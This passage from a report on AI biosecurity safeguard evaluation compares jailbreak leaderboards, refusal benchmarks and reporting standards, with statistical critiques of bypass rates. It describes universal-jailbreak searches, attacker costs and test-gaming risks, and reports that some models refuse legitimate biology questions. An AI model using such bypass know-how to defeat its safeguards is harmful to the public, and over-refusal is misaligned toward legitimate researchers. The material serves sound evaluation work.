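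This minimum depends partly on how long the testers kept going. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random variants without success, the figure would have been about ten times higher for the same model. Of the 20 combinations of model and domain, 12 had no universal jailbreak. All 12 have the same minimum of $14,200, so nobody can use it to rank them.

The minimum may also be too high. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum, $14,200, for an attacker who screens variants and for one who runs the full test on each. Against a well-defended model, nearly every variant should fail the screen and so use eight queries instead of 103. By their formula, the screening attacker's minimum would then be about $1,100, as much as 13 times lower. The real difference in costs between models could be much smaller or far larger, so FAR.AI's claim that they differ "over a hundredfold" is less certain than the ranking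 of the models.

### A tie in biology

The headline result is misleading for biological weapons. FAR.AI says in its launch post that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", but that figure comes entirely from the four domains other than biology. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or any of the other three models, and none of the red-teamer's 500 variants was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 either.

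This is probably because all four companies have concentrated on biology. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, each company's systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model produced an answer. Google's systems blocked none of the cyber or explosives requests at that stage. These results fit Davies's explanation that safeguards are strongest where companies have done the most work.

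The Grok results also show that comparing a model with its predecessor can mislead. Ten of the red-teamer's variants were universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, so xAI could truthfully have announced that it had eliminated these jailbreaks. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The four tied models may not be equally safe in biology, because a variant that worked on 70% of the biology requests counts the same as one that never worked. The automated grader also missed about a third of the biology successes that human reviewers found, so even a jailbreak that always worked could have scored below 75%.

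### Other ways to count a failure

By November 2026 all four companies had released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent scores, including results from a biological misuse test of 54 models. The test measures the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with biological weapons succeeds on one attempt. The rate is 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

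If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 11 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 24 on GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a small difference for a determined attacker. Gray Swan counts each success separately, whereas FAR.AI counts only attacks that work across most of a domain. A model that occasionally fails against many different attacks could therefore score badly on Gray Swan's test and perfectly on FAR.AI's.

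BioTIER tests models with 542 prompts and no jailbreaks. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand and sorted them into three tiers. Two tiers are hazardous, one with 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics and the other with 149 on dual-use research. The third has 144 harmless prompts, some of which come close to dangerous topics.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. They counted a block by the developer's filter as a refusal. For other responses, three grading models decided by majority vote whether the answer contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. If it did, the answer counted as compliance, even if it came with warnings. Vague answers that lacked the substance counted as refusals.

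Across the two hazardous tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Models that refused harmless questions mostly did so when the subject was sensitive. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that developers could correct many of these errors without reducing safety by better defining the boundary between harmless and hazardous questions.

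The test also exposed a gap in most developers' safeguards. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not identify. Even the four most cautious models did poorly on it. A company that compared its new model only with its previous one might never have noticed, because both would have failed in the same way.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that, in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 56.7% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.7 refused about 80% of the hazardous prompts and answered at least 97% of the harmless ones. Neither model is better on both measures, so anyone who wants a single ranking must first decide how many refusals of harmless prompts to accept for each additional hazardous prompt refused.

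| Test | Attack | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | 1,500 fixed variants | One variant works on more than 75% of a domain's requests |
| Biological misuse test (Gray Swan) | Jailbreaks, in one message or several | An attempt succeeds |
| BioTIER, hazardous prompts (Marshall and colleagues) | None | The answer contains the requested substance |
| BioTIER, harmless prompts (Marshall and colleagues) | None | The model refuses or gives only generic information |

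Because their definitions differ so much, the tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the week of 29 June 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, even with the red-teamer's variants, but many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 2 July, SecureBio ran BioTIER on both models, and GPT-5.5 refused 52.3% of the hazardous prompts while Gemini refused 73.5%.

Part of the explanation is that Gemini's failures in the random search were all outside biology. The tests also measure different things. FAR.AI chose requests that nearly every model already recognised as harmful and tested how well the refusals held. BioTIER includes many dual-use questions that a developer might deliberately allow, so its score depends heavily on which questions the developer chooses to allow. GPT-5.5 could answer many of these questions and still be hard to bypass on the requests it refuses.

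When there are several shared tests, developers can also advertise the one on which their model does well. xAI announced that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model on BioSecBench-Refusal, which uses agent tasks with concealed hazards, and the only one to score above 50% on both the hazardous and the routine tasks. That is an achievement on a difficult test, but the test involves no jailbreaks, and the result does not show whether xAI has repaired the weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5.

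### Fixed tests and determined attackers

The most serious objection to a fixed test is that real attackers adapt, as the participants in Anthropic's public challenge did. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt attacks automatically, because running them across so many variants and requests would have been too expensive. As they acknowledge, these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so a fixed test is least informative about the models that do best on it.

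For example, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A few months later, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants was a universal cyber jailbreak for the model. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so the results do not strictly conflict. But given the Institute's record, it would be unwise to treat a zero on the leaderboard as evidence that the Institute's testers would now fail.

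In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, co-author Adam Gleave explains that FAR.AI's test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The organisation calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model that passes may still be insecure. Under its accompanying Minimal Standard, developers should protect against attacks that people can readily find, using defences that competitors already run in their products, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have prevented.

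This argument supports the failing grades, because if a fixed, simple attack works on most requests in a domain, a smarter attacker should do at least as well. The passing grades are much less informative, and in biology the random search produced only passing grades. A test that all four leading models pass can still catch a new model with weak safeguards or a model that gets worse, but it cannot help anyone choose among the four.

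Gray Swan gets its attacks from people, who compete to break anonymised models and adjust their attacks to what they see. It has paid more than $1 million in prizes across 19 competitions. In the November 2026 competition, which was not limited to biology, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% on the easiest. Collected attacks lose some of the benefit of this adjustment when testers replay them on a later model, since nobody designed them for its safeguards. Running a new competition for every release would solve that, but the participants and their skills would differ each time, and a shared test is supposed to keep such conditions constant.

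Developers may also train their models to pass the test. A company that knows the 67 building blocks could teach its filters to recognise them without blocking other attacks. FAR.AI's random sampling makes memorising particular variants useless, and the Minimal Standard is meant to encourage developers to block whole families of common attacks. The risk is greater for a fixed list of questions. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025), an earlier shared test of safeguards, published 500 of its roughly 1,010 adversarial prompts and withheld the rest to keep them out of training data.

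Even a successful repair can be hard to interpret. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Outside testing improved one layer of protection. But because the test prompted the repair, a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the model would refuse related requests that were not in the test. SecureBio would need new questions to find out.

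Keeping the questions private reduces this problem but prevents outsiders from checking them. Gray Swan does not release its test items, so a reader who sees the 2.9% figure cannot judge how dangerous the requests were or how useful an answer had to be to count. SecureBio gives BioTIER's prompts to developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Restricting access this way is a reasonable compromise, since publishing everything would help attackers as well as critics, but most readers still have to trust the testers.

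A shared test could also apply the same flawed measure of success to every model. FAR.AI's graders check that an answer is relevant, specific and similar in content to reference answers from another jailbroken model, but not whether it is accurate. BioTIER's scoring does not consider accuracy either. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions could therefore rank below one that refused, even though neither would have helped an attacker. Timm and colleagues doubt that this would change their ranking, because the differences between models are so large, but they plan for later editions to measure more of what jailbroken models can do.

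## The case for reporting bypass and performance together

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares how easily attackers can get past different models' safeguards, but it leaves out how much a successful attacker gains. Supporters of reporting both argue that what a developer should do next depends on the combination. A developer whose model knows little dangerous biology has time to improve a weak safeguard before releasing anything more capable. But if the model could seriously help someone build a weapon, one failure of even a strong safeguard could be disastrous, so the developer has to keep attacking its own safeguard and protect the model from theft.

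### Before and after safeguards

FAR.AI researchers made this argument in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), more than a year before they launched the leaderboard. They asked developers to report two sets of results for every model. "Pre-mitigation" tests use a variant without safeguards, while "post-mitigation" tests use a version with safeguards to find out which requests it will carry out. The results can combine in four ways.

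| | Safeguarded model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | Possibly safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Possibly safe to offer through the developer's own servers, with restrictions and strong security | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

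Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. The knowledge scores alone would not have shown this large difference in safeguards. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on knowledge, so refusal figures alone would not have shown how much more an attacker could gain by bypassing o1 than by bypassing Gemini.

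Even with paired figures, someone still has to decide how much ability is too much, and the response to these results depends on that limit. If the limit is 60% on the knowledge test, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. If it is 80%, all four models could be released, though GPT-4o's safeguards would still need work before OpenAI built a more capable model.

The same paper examined what six developers had published about their models. Only OpenAI, in its report on o1, gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not state how often that version refused, and it published no results for the safeguarded one. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and wrote that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Meta wrote one sentence about biological and similar weapons, reporting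 no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 without identifying the version tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of tests on either version. Outside evaluators could not supply the missing results, since most of them also had access only to the safeguarded models.

This audit is old, and developers' claims have changed since. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. That puts them in the bottom row of the table. They can no longer argue that a bypass would be harmless because the model knows too little, so their case for release depends on safeguards.

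### GovAI's seven recommendations

A comparison of results before and after safeguards are added still leaves out attempts to bypass them. The first set of tests measures what the model can do without safeguards, and the second often measures only how it responds to people who ask plainly. Bowen and colleagues separately requested evidence that the safeguards are not easy to bypass.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, combined the two in its June 2026 report by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

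1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they block harmless prompts.
2. Report the robustness of safeguards in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass them and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, since one model may have different safeguards for different users and platforms.
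4. Specify how safeguard requirements become stricter as a model's biological uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead the developer to reassess and update its safeguards.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the restrictions on the model.

The first two recommendations are based on the principle that results should be comparable across companies. The third is based on the principle that safeguards depend on where and to whom a developer offers the model, and the fourth and fifth on the principle that safeguards must change over time. The last two protect legitimate science.

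The second recommendation is to report a model's performance during a bypass. The score with safeguards off is usually a ceiling on that performance, but even this is uncertain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Training a model not to refuse can apparently damage its abilities too. Testing the model through a working bypass avoids having to guess how far its bypassed score differs from its safeguards-off score.

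The third recommendation matters most when one model has several versions. A bypass time for Claude Fable 5, for example, can't be used to estimate the risk from Claude Mythos 5, its counterpart for trusted partners, because that risk depends on whom Anthropic trusts and how closely it supervises them. A single pair of bypass and performance figures for the model would describe at most one of these deployments.

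Reporting both figures also makes the fourth recommendation practical. If a company publishes only one of them, nobody outside the company can check whether it is following the rule that safeguards must get stronger as uplift rises.

GovAI admits that today's tests mostly cover the safeguards around the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a wider framework that includes both, and suggests combining the results into "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. These levels could help officials, but if a developer published one without the figures behind it, readers again couldn't tell a weak model from a well-guarded one.

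### GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and off

SecureBio's December 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes closer to reporting bypass and performance together than SecureBio's one-week test of GPT-5.5 in April, which covered only versions with the biological filter disabled. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards, so SecureBio could examine the safeguard layers separately. The table shows how often each variant refused requests in an agent test on evading safety screening.

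| Variant | What it isolates | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All biological safeguards off ("railfree") | The model's underlying ability | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early version | The refusals trained into the model | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | The same refusals after OpenAI's repair | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | What an ordinary user would encounter | 100% |

SecureBio used the railfree variant to measure how well the model could do the hazardous task. The variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% scored by the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. On a virology troubleshooting test, the early version with its classifiers off scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores on such tests, so the scores measure only the quality of the answers the model gives. A user facing the full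 safeguards would get much less help.

The early version's 2.1% was surprising because previous pre-release models had refused every request in this test, even without their classifiers. The figure slightly overstates the problem, since in some cases the model switched to a less dangerous version of the task before helping. SecureBio warns that this help could still be useful to someone with harmful aims.

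OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October and received its preliminary findings four days later. It supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. A report on the production versions alone would have shown a perfect score and no sign of a problem. The missing refusals would have mattered only if someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for trusted users, which are the cases where a second layer is useful.

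The report still lacks half of what GovAI asks for. SecureBio lists four kinds of test (knowledge questions, agent tasks, the BioTIER refusal test and manual questioning by virologists), but does not describe any of them as a search for jailbreaks. Its results show how much help the model could give if its safeguards failed completely and which layers refuse a direct request, but not how long a bypass takes or how well the model works during one. Gray Swan's bypass rate of 2.9% for the same model provides part of the missing information, but it comes from different requests and a different grader, so combining it with SecureBio's scores would be guesswork.

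Reports that give a bypass figure should also give the model's refusal rate without a jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker would not have needed one for about a third of SecureBio's high-risk prompts.

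### Which safeguard refused?

SecureBio could distinguish the layers because OpenAI switched some of them off. Most outside testers see only the final reply. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how this can lead them to credit the wrong safeguard when they test biology assistants that run on another company's model. The model's provider applies its own safeguards first, and a request refused at that stage never reaches the filter added by the assistant's developer. A tester who records only the refusal may attribute it to the developer's filter.

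Mahato measures how well safeguards discriminate between requests. Selectivity, *S*, is the share of risky requests on which the safeguards intervene, minus the share of matched harmless requests on which they do so. An intervention can be a refusal, a warning or a redaction. Total selectivity divides exactly into two parts:

$$S = S_{\text{provider}} + \Delta S_{\text{added filter}}$$

Suppose a tester sends 100 risky requests and 100 harmless ones. The provider refuses 60 of the risky requests and 10 of the harmless ones, a selectivity of 50 percentage points. The added filter sees the remaining 40 risky and 90 harmless requests and blocks a tenth of each group, or 4 risky and 9 harmless requests. Its contribution is minus 5 points, which lowers the whole system's selectivity to 45. Someone who saw only the final results would think the filter was working well, although the system separates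 risky requests from harmless ones better without it.

Similarly, two of six combinations of model and added filter in Mahato's tests met the study's standard, which required positive selectivity and interventions on no more than 20% of legitimate biology questions, with a margin for statistical error. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the provider's own refusals accounted for 55.3 points of selectivity, while the two added filters contributed −4.3 and 0.0 points. Both combinations met the standard because of the same refusals by Claude, although the final results suggested that the two filters had succeeded.

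The accounting also shows who is responsible for over-refusal. In an earlier part of the study, the provider's safeguards refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Provider safeguards refused none of those sent to Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. A developer who wanted to restrict no more than 20% of legitimate questions could not have done so with either Claude model, because an added filter cannot reverse the provider's refusals.

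Knowing which layer acted first does not show what the next one would have done. In the screening test, all the refusals by GPT-6.2 Astra's production versions came from system-level blocks. A report could have attributed those refusals correctly without showing that the early version had almost no safeguards behind the blocks. Finding that out requires rerunning the test with the outer layers disabled, so a good paired report needs those results as well as refusal rates for each layer.

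Refusals are also easier to attribute than partial answers. When a filter redacts a reply or adds a warning, testers need to know how much useful information remains. Mahato tried three families of automated grader to measure this, and none met the accuracy standards set in advance. Mahato therefore does not claim that any filter removed dangerous content. The study also did not measure whether the answers would help a real person.

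### What existing standards and laws require

Developers can already follow several reporting standards, but none requires them to report both how easily safeguards are bypassed and how well the bypassed model performs. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. Under its criteria, developers should identify the version they tested, list the active safeguards and disclose whether testers tried to bypass them. For full credit, the report must also describe how rigorous those attempts were, for example by giving the hours spent. Another criterion covers results under different conditions, such as varying levels of safeguards, but a developer that ran no such tests can get full credit by explaining why.

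STREAM makes performance figures much easier to interpret, but its first version does not require a bypass figure because it excludes red-teaming. GovAI's second recommendation fills that gap. Righetti worked on both STREAM and the GovAI recommendation.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. No report fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, which readers need to know before they can treat a low score as reassuring. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so most others would probably have done worse.

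Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by how widely developers should share it. It recommends publishing benchmark accuracy and general risk levels before and after safeguards, but keeping specific vulnerabilities private until the developer fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. A bypass time could arguably be public because it reveals no method. But the Forum also advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, and publishing a ten-minute bypass time beside a model's name would do so. The guidelines therefore support publishing performance results much more than bypass times.

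AEF-1 is an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside testers. SecureBio, which helped develop it, says that to comply it requests model versions without safety filters or safety training, names the configurations it received, and states publicly when its access was inadequate. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable results. These practices make it possible to report bypass and performance together and make such a report more trustworthy, but they do not require testers to measure how much effort a bypass takes.

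The law is even less specific. The second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, required a comparison of a model's assessed risk with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues welcomed that wording, but a developer could make this comparison without reporting a bypass rate or the model's score under a bypass. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that existing requirements give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the EU AI Office. Its nine recommendations include reports on how well safeguards perform and withstand attack, and a standard format for reporting uplift. Some would need new guidance from the Office or a revised code.

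California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms but did not explicitly require results before and after safeguards. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but it does not require a bypass figure or a performance figure. Developers can therefore decide for themselves whether to publish both figures in a comparable form.

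### Cost, access and false precision

Developers can reuse much of the work when they report bypass and performance together for every deployment. Deployments of the same model share its underlying ability, so a developer can measure that once, and deployments with identical safeguards can share a bypass figure. The search for bypasses would still take a lot of time. Participants in Anthropic's test of its production classifiers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a single system. After testers find a working bypass, using it to put a few hundred benchmark questions to the model should add little work. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and it examined several variants in that time.

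A related objection is that one sound argument for safety is enough, so a developer that can show its model has no dangerous ability should not also have to pay for an expensive attack on the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the safeguards as well helps developers prepare for more capable models. This benefit is modest for a small company whose model is far below any dangerous level, and a light test of refusals would probably be enough there. The objection is much weaker for companies that already say their models may be dangerous.

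Access is a harder problem because only the developer can supply a safeguards-off version of a closed model, so Bowen and colleagues had to use multiple-choice questions as a substitute. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with powerful cyber abilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this decision an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Outside testers who rely on such choices will produce complete paired reports only for developers that cooperate.

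Bowen and colleagues would require developers to give government agencies versions of their models without safeguards, under strict security. The agencies could then publish summaries. This is risky because thieves would most want to steal a version that refuses nothing, and some companies would have to create one just for the tests. But sharing access to a version that a developer already made for its own testing would add less risk than creating a new one. Developers could also let the agency run its tests on their servers instead of handing over a copy.

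The most persuasive objection is that the two numbers may look more precise than the evidence allows. In the FAR.AI case study, 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six requests. If a model complied with five, and the 39 were a random sample of similar requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%.

The performance figure can be just as unreliable. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test, the same as o1. Reed and colleagues note that when SecureBio used the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A paired report using the easier version would have implied that bypassing o3 gave an attacker no more help with virology than bypassing o1.

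A score also means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

These are good reasons to publish ranges, test versions and expert scores beside the headline figures, as STREAM recommends, but weaker reasons to withhold one of the two figures, because the decisions in Bowen and colleagues' table do not require exact numbers. An official mainly needs to know whether a bypass takes minutes or weeks, and whether the bypassed model performs like a novice or an expert. If even rounded figures would be too sensitive, Bowen and colleagues would accept a statement of which thresholds the model had crossed.

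Each pair of figures also needs a date. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. After that change, a report published at launch would have described outdated safeguards.

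## The case that these figures prove less than they seem to

Sceptics argue that a bypass rate can be reported precisely, with its range, date and test version, and still not support the conclusion that a developer or reader draws from it.

### When two bypass rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when a difference between two bypass rates shows a real difference between two systems. It starts with the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard one. If the researchers followed patients on the new drug for two years and the others for three, these rates can't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

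In their account, a comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. Each team has to define what counts as a success, which harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts they get. The second is measurement validity, which means that the test measures the quantity the team defined. The requests have to be harmful, and the grader has to recognise a success.

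Suppose several teams test the same model, which has an independent 2% chance of complying on each attempt at a harmful request. Each team uses 100 requests, but their test designs differ.

| Test design | Expected bypass rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt per request | 2% |
| Fifty attempts per request, and any success counts | 64% |
| One attempt per request, but 30 of the requests are harmless and the model answers them | 31% |
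| One attempt per request, but the grader counts a tenth of the failed attempts as successes | 12% |

A reader who took these for four different models would think that one was about 30 times easier to bypass than another.

Published studies have had all of these problems. One compared two attack methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues put unmodified prompts to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study, with a different grader, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) add in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not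 Enough* that an attack's success varies with its settings, so a rate measured at one setting may be unrepresentative.

The requests used in a test can also be flawed, because some may not break the developer's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study's set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Dual-use questions create a similar problem in biology, since a developer may have decided to allow them.

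Grading errors are harder to spot. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems, A and B, that attackers bypass on half of all attempts. A grader that is right 80% of the time on both reports 46% for A and 60% for B, because it makes different mistakes on each. In 100 attempts on A, it recognises 38 of the 50 successes and counts 8 failures as successes. On B, it recognises 45 successes and counts 15 failures as successes. If B's true rate were only 40%, the same grader would still report 54%, making B look worse than A even though it is safer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that such errors can also reverse the ranking of two attacks.

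Such errors occur in practice. Researchers found that their graders often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes a moderation tool that flagged three of 1,040 responses and missed all 48 successful attacks. The tool looked for toxic language, but most of the successful attacks produced harmful instructions that contained none. It would probably grade biology responses poorly, because a dangerous protocol can read like any other protocol.

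FAR.AI runs the same test on every model, which keeps the requests and the number of attempts constant, but the grader may still be more accurate on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers publish the grader's accuracy for each system and, where relevant, each attack.

### What a clean result is worth

Developers also use bypass tests to argue that a single model is safe, often because testers found no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Kaur accepts the criticism of comparisons but thinks calling safety tests worthless is an overreaction.

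The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and gives harmful output on a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of prompts, or it is acceptable and does so on a smaller share *p*<sub>0</sub>. If the prompts are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> for the unsafe model and (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> for the acceptable one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

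$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one fails on 0.05%, the unsafe model is (0.999/0.9995)<sup>520</sup>, or 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to pass all 520. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe would still think there was a 44% chance after it passed.

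Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\right]}$$

Kaur also considers a simpler standard based on false certification, the chance that an unsafe model passes without a single failure. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep this chance below 5%, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 0.05. The table shows how quickly the requirements grow as harm becomes rarer. In the rows on odds, the acceptable model has half the unsafe model's harm rate.

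| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The eight public test sets that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items each. Most are large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate with reasonable confidence, but all are far too small to rule out a rate of 0.01%.

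A test that rarely certifies an unacceptable model may still fail to distinguish it from an acceptable one. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. A clean result would be fairly good evidence that a model is acceptable (a likelihood ratio of 0.22), but most models with that acceptable rate would not achieve one.

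How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, then under Kaur's rule the test must cut those odds to a hundredth. A biological catastrophe could easily justify a much higher ratio. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has established whether biological misuse falls below that rate, and Kaur does not claim that it does.

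### What the arithmetic assumes

All these numbers depend on the prompts being independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others in the same family. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% harm rate then rises from 0.5% to roughly 6%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

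Estimates of how many attempts an attacker would need also assume the same chance of success on every request. Two models could each fail on 2% of attempts across 100 requests, but one might have a 2% chance of failing on every request, while the other always answers the same two requests and never answers the other 98. After 50 attempts at each request, an attacker would have bypassed the first model on about 64 requests and the second on two. The estimates of 11 attempts for Gemini 4 Neon and 24 for GPT-6.2 Astra, based on Gray Swan's rates, therefore hold only if failures are spread evenly across requests.

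Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the settings of the Llama 2 models. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts changed considerably.

As Kaur stresses, the harm rate also depends on the prompts, the attack and the grader, not just the model. A model might give no harmful biology answers to 100,000 plain requests and then answer nearly everything once someone finds a universal jailbreak. Testing more plain requests would reveal almost nothing about that risk.

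### Tests that break every model

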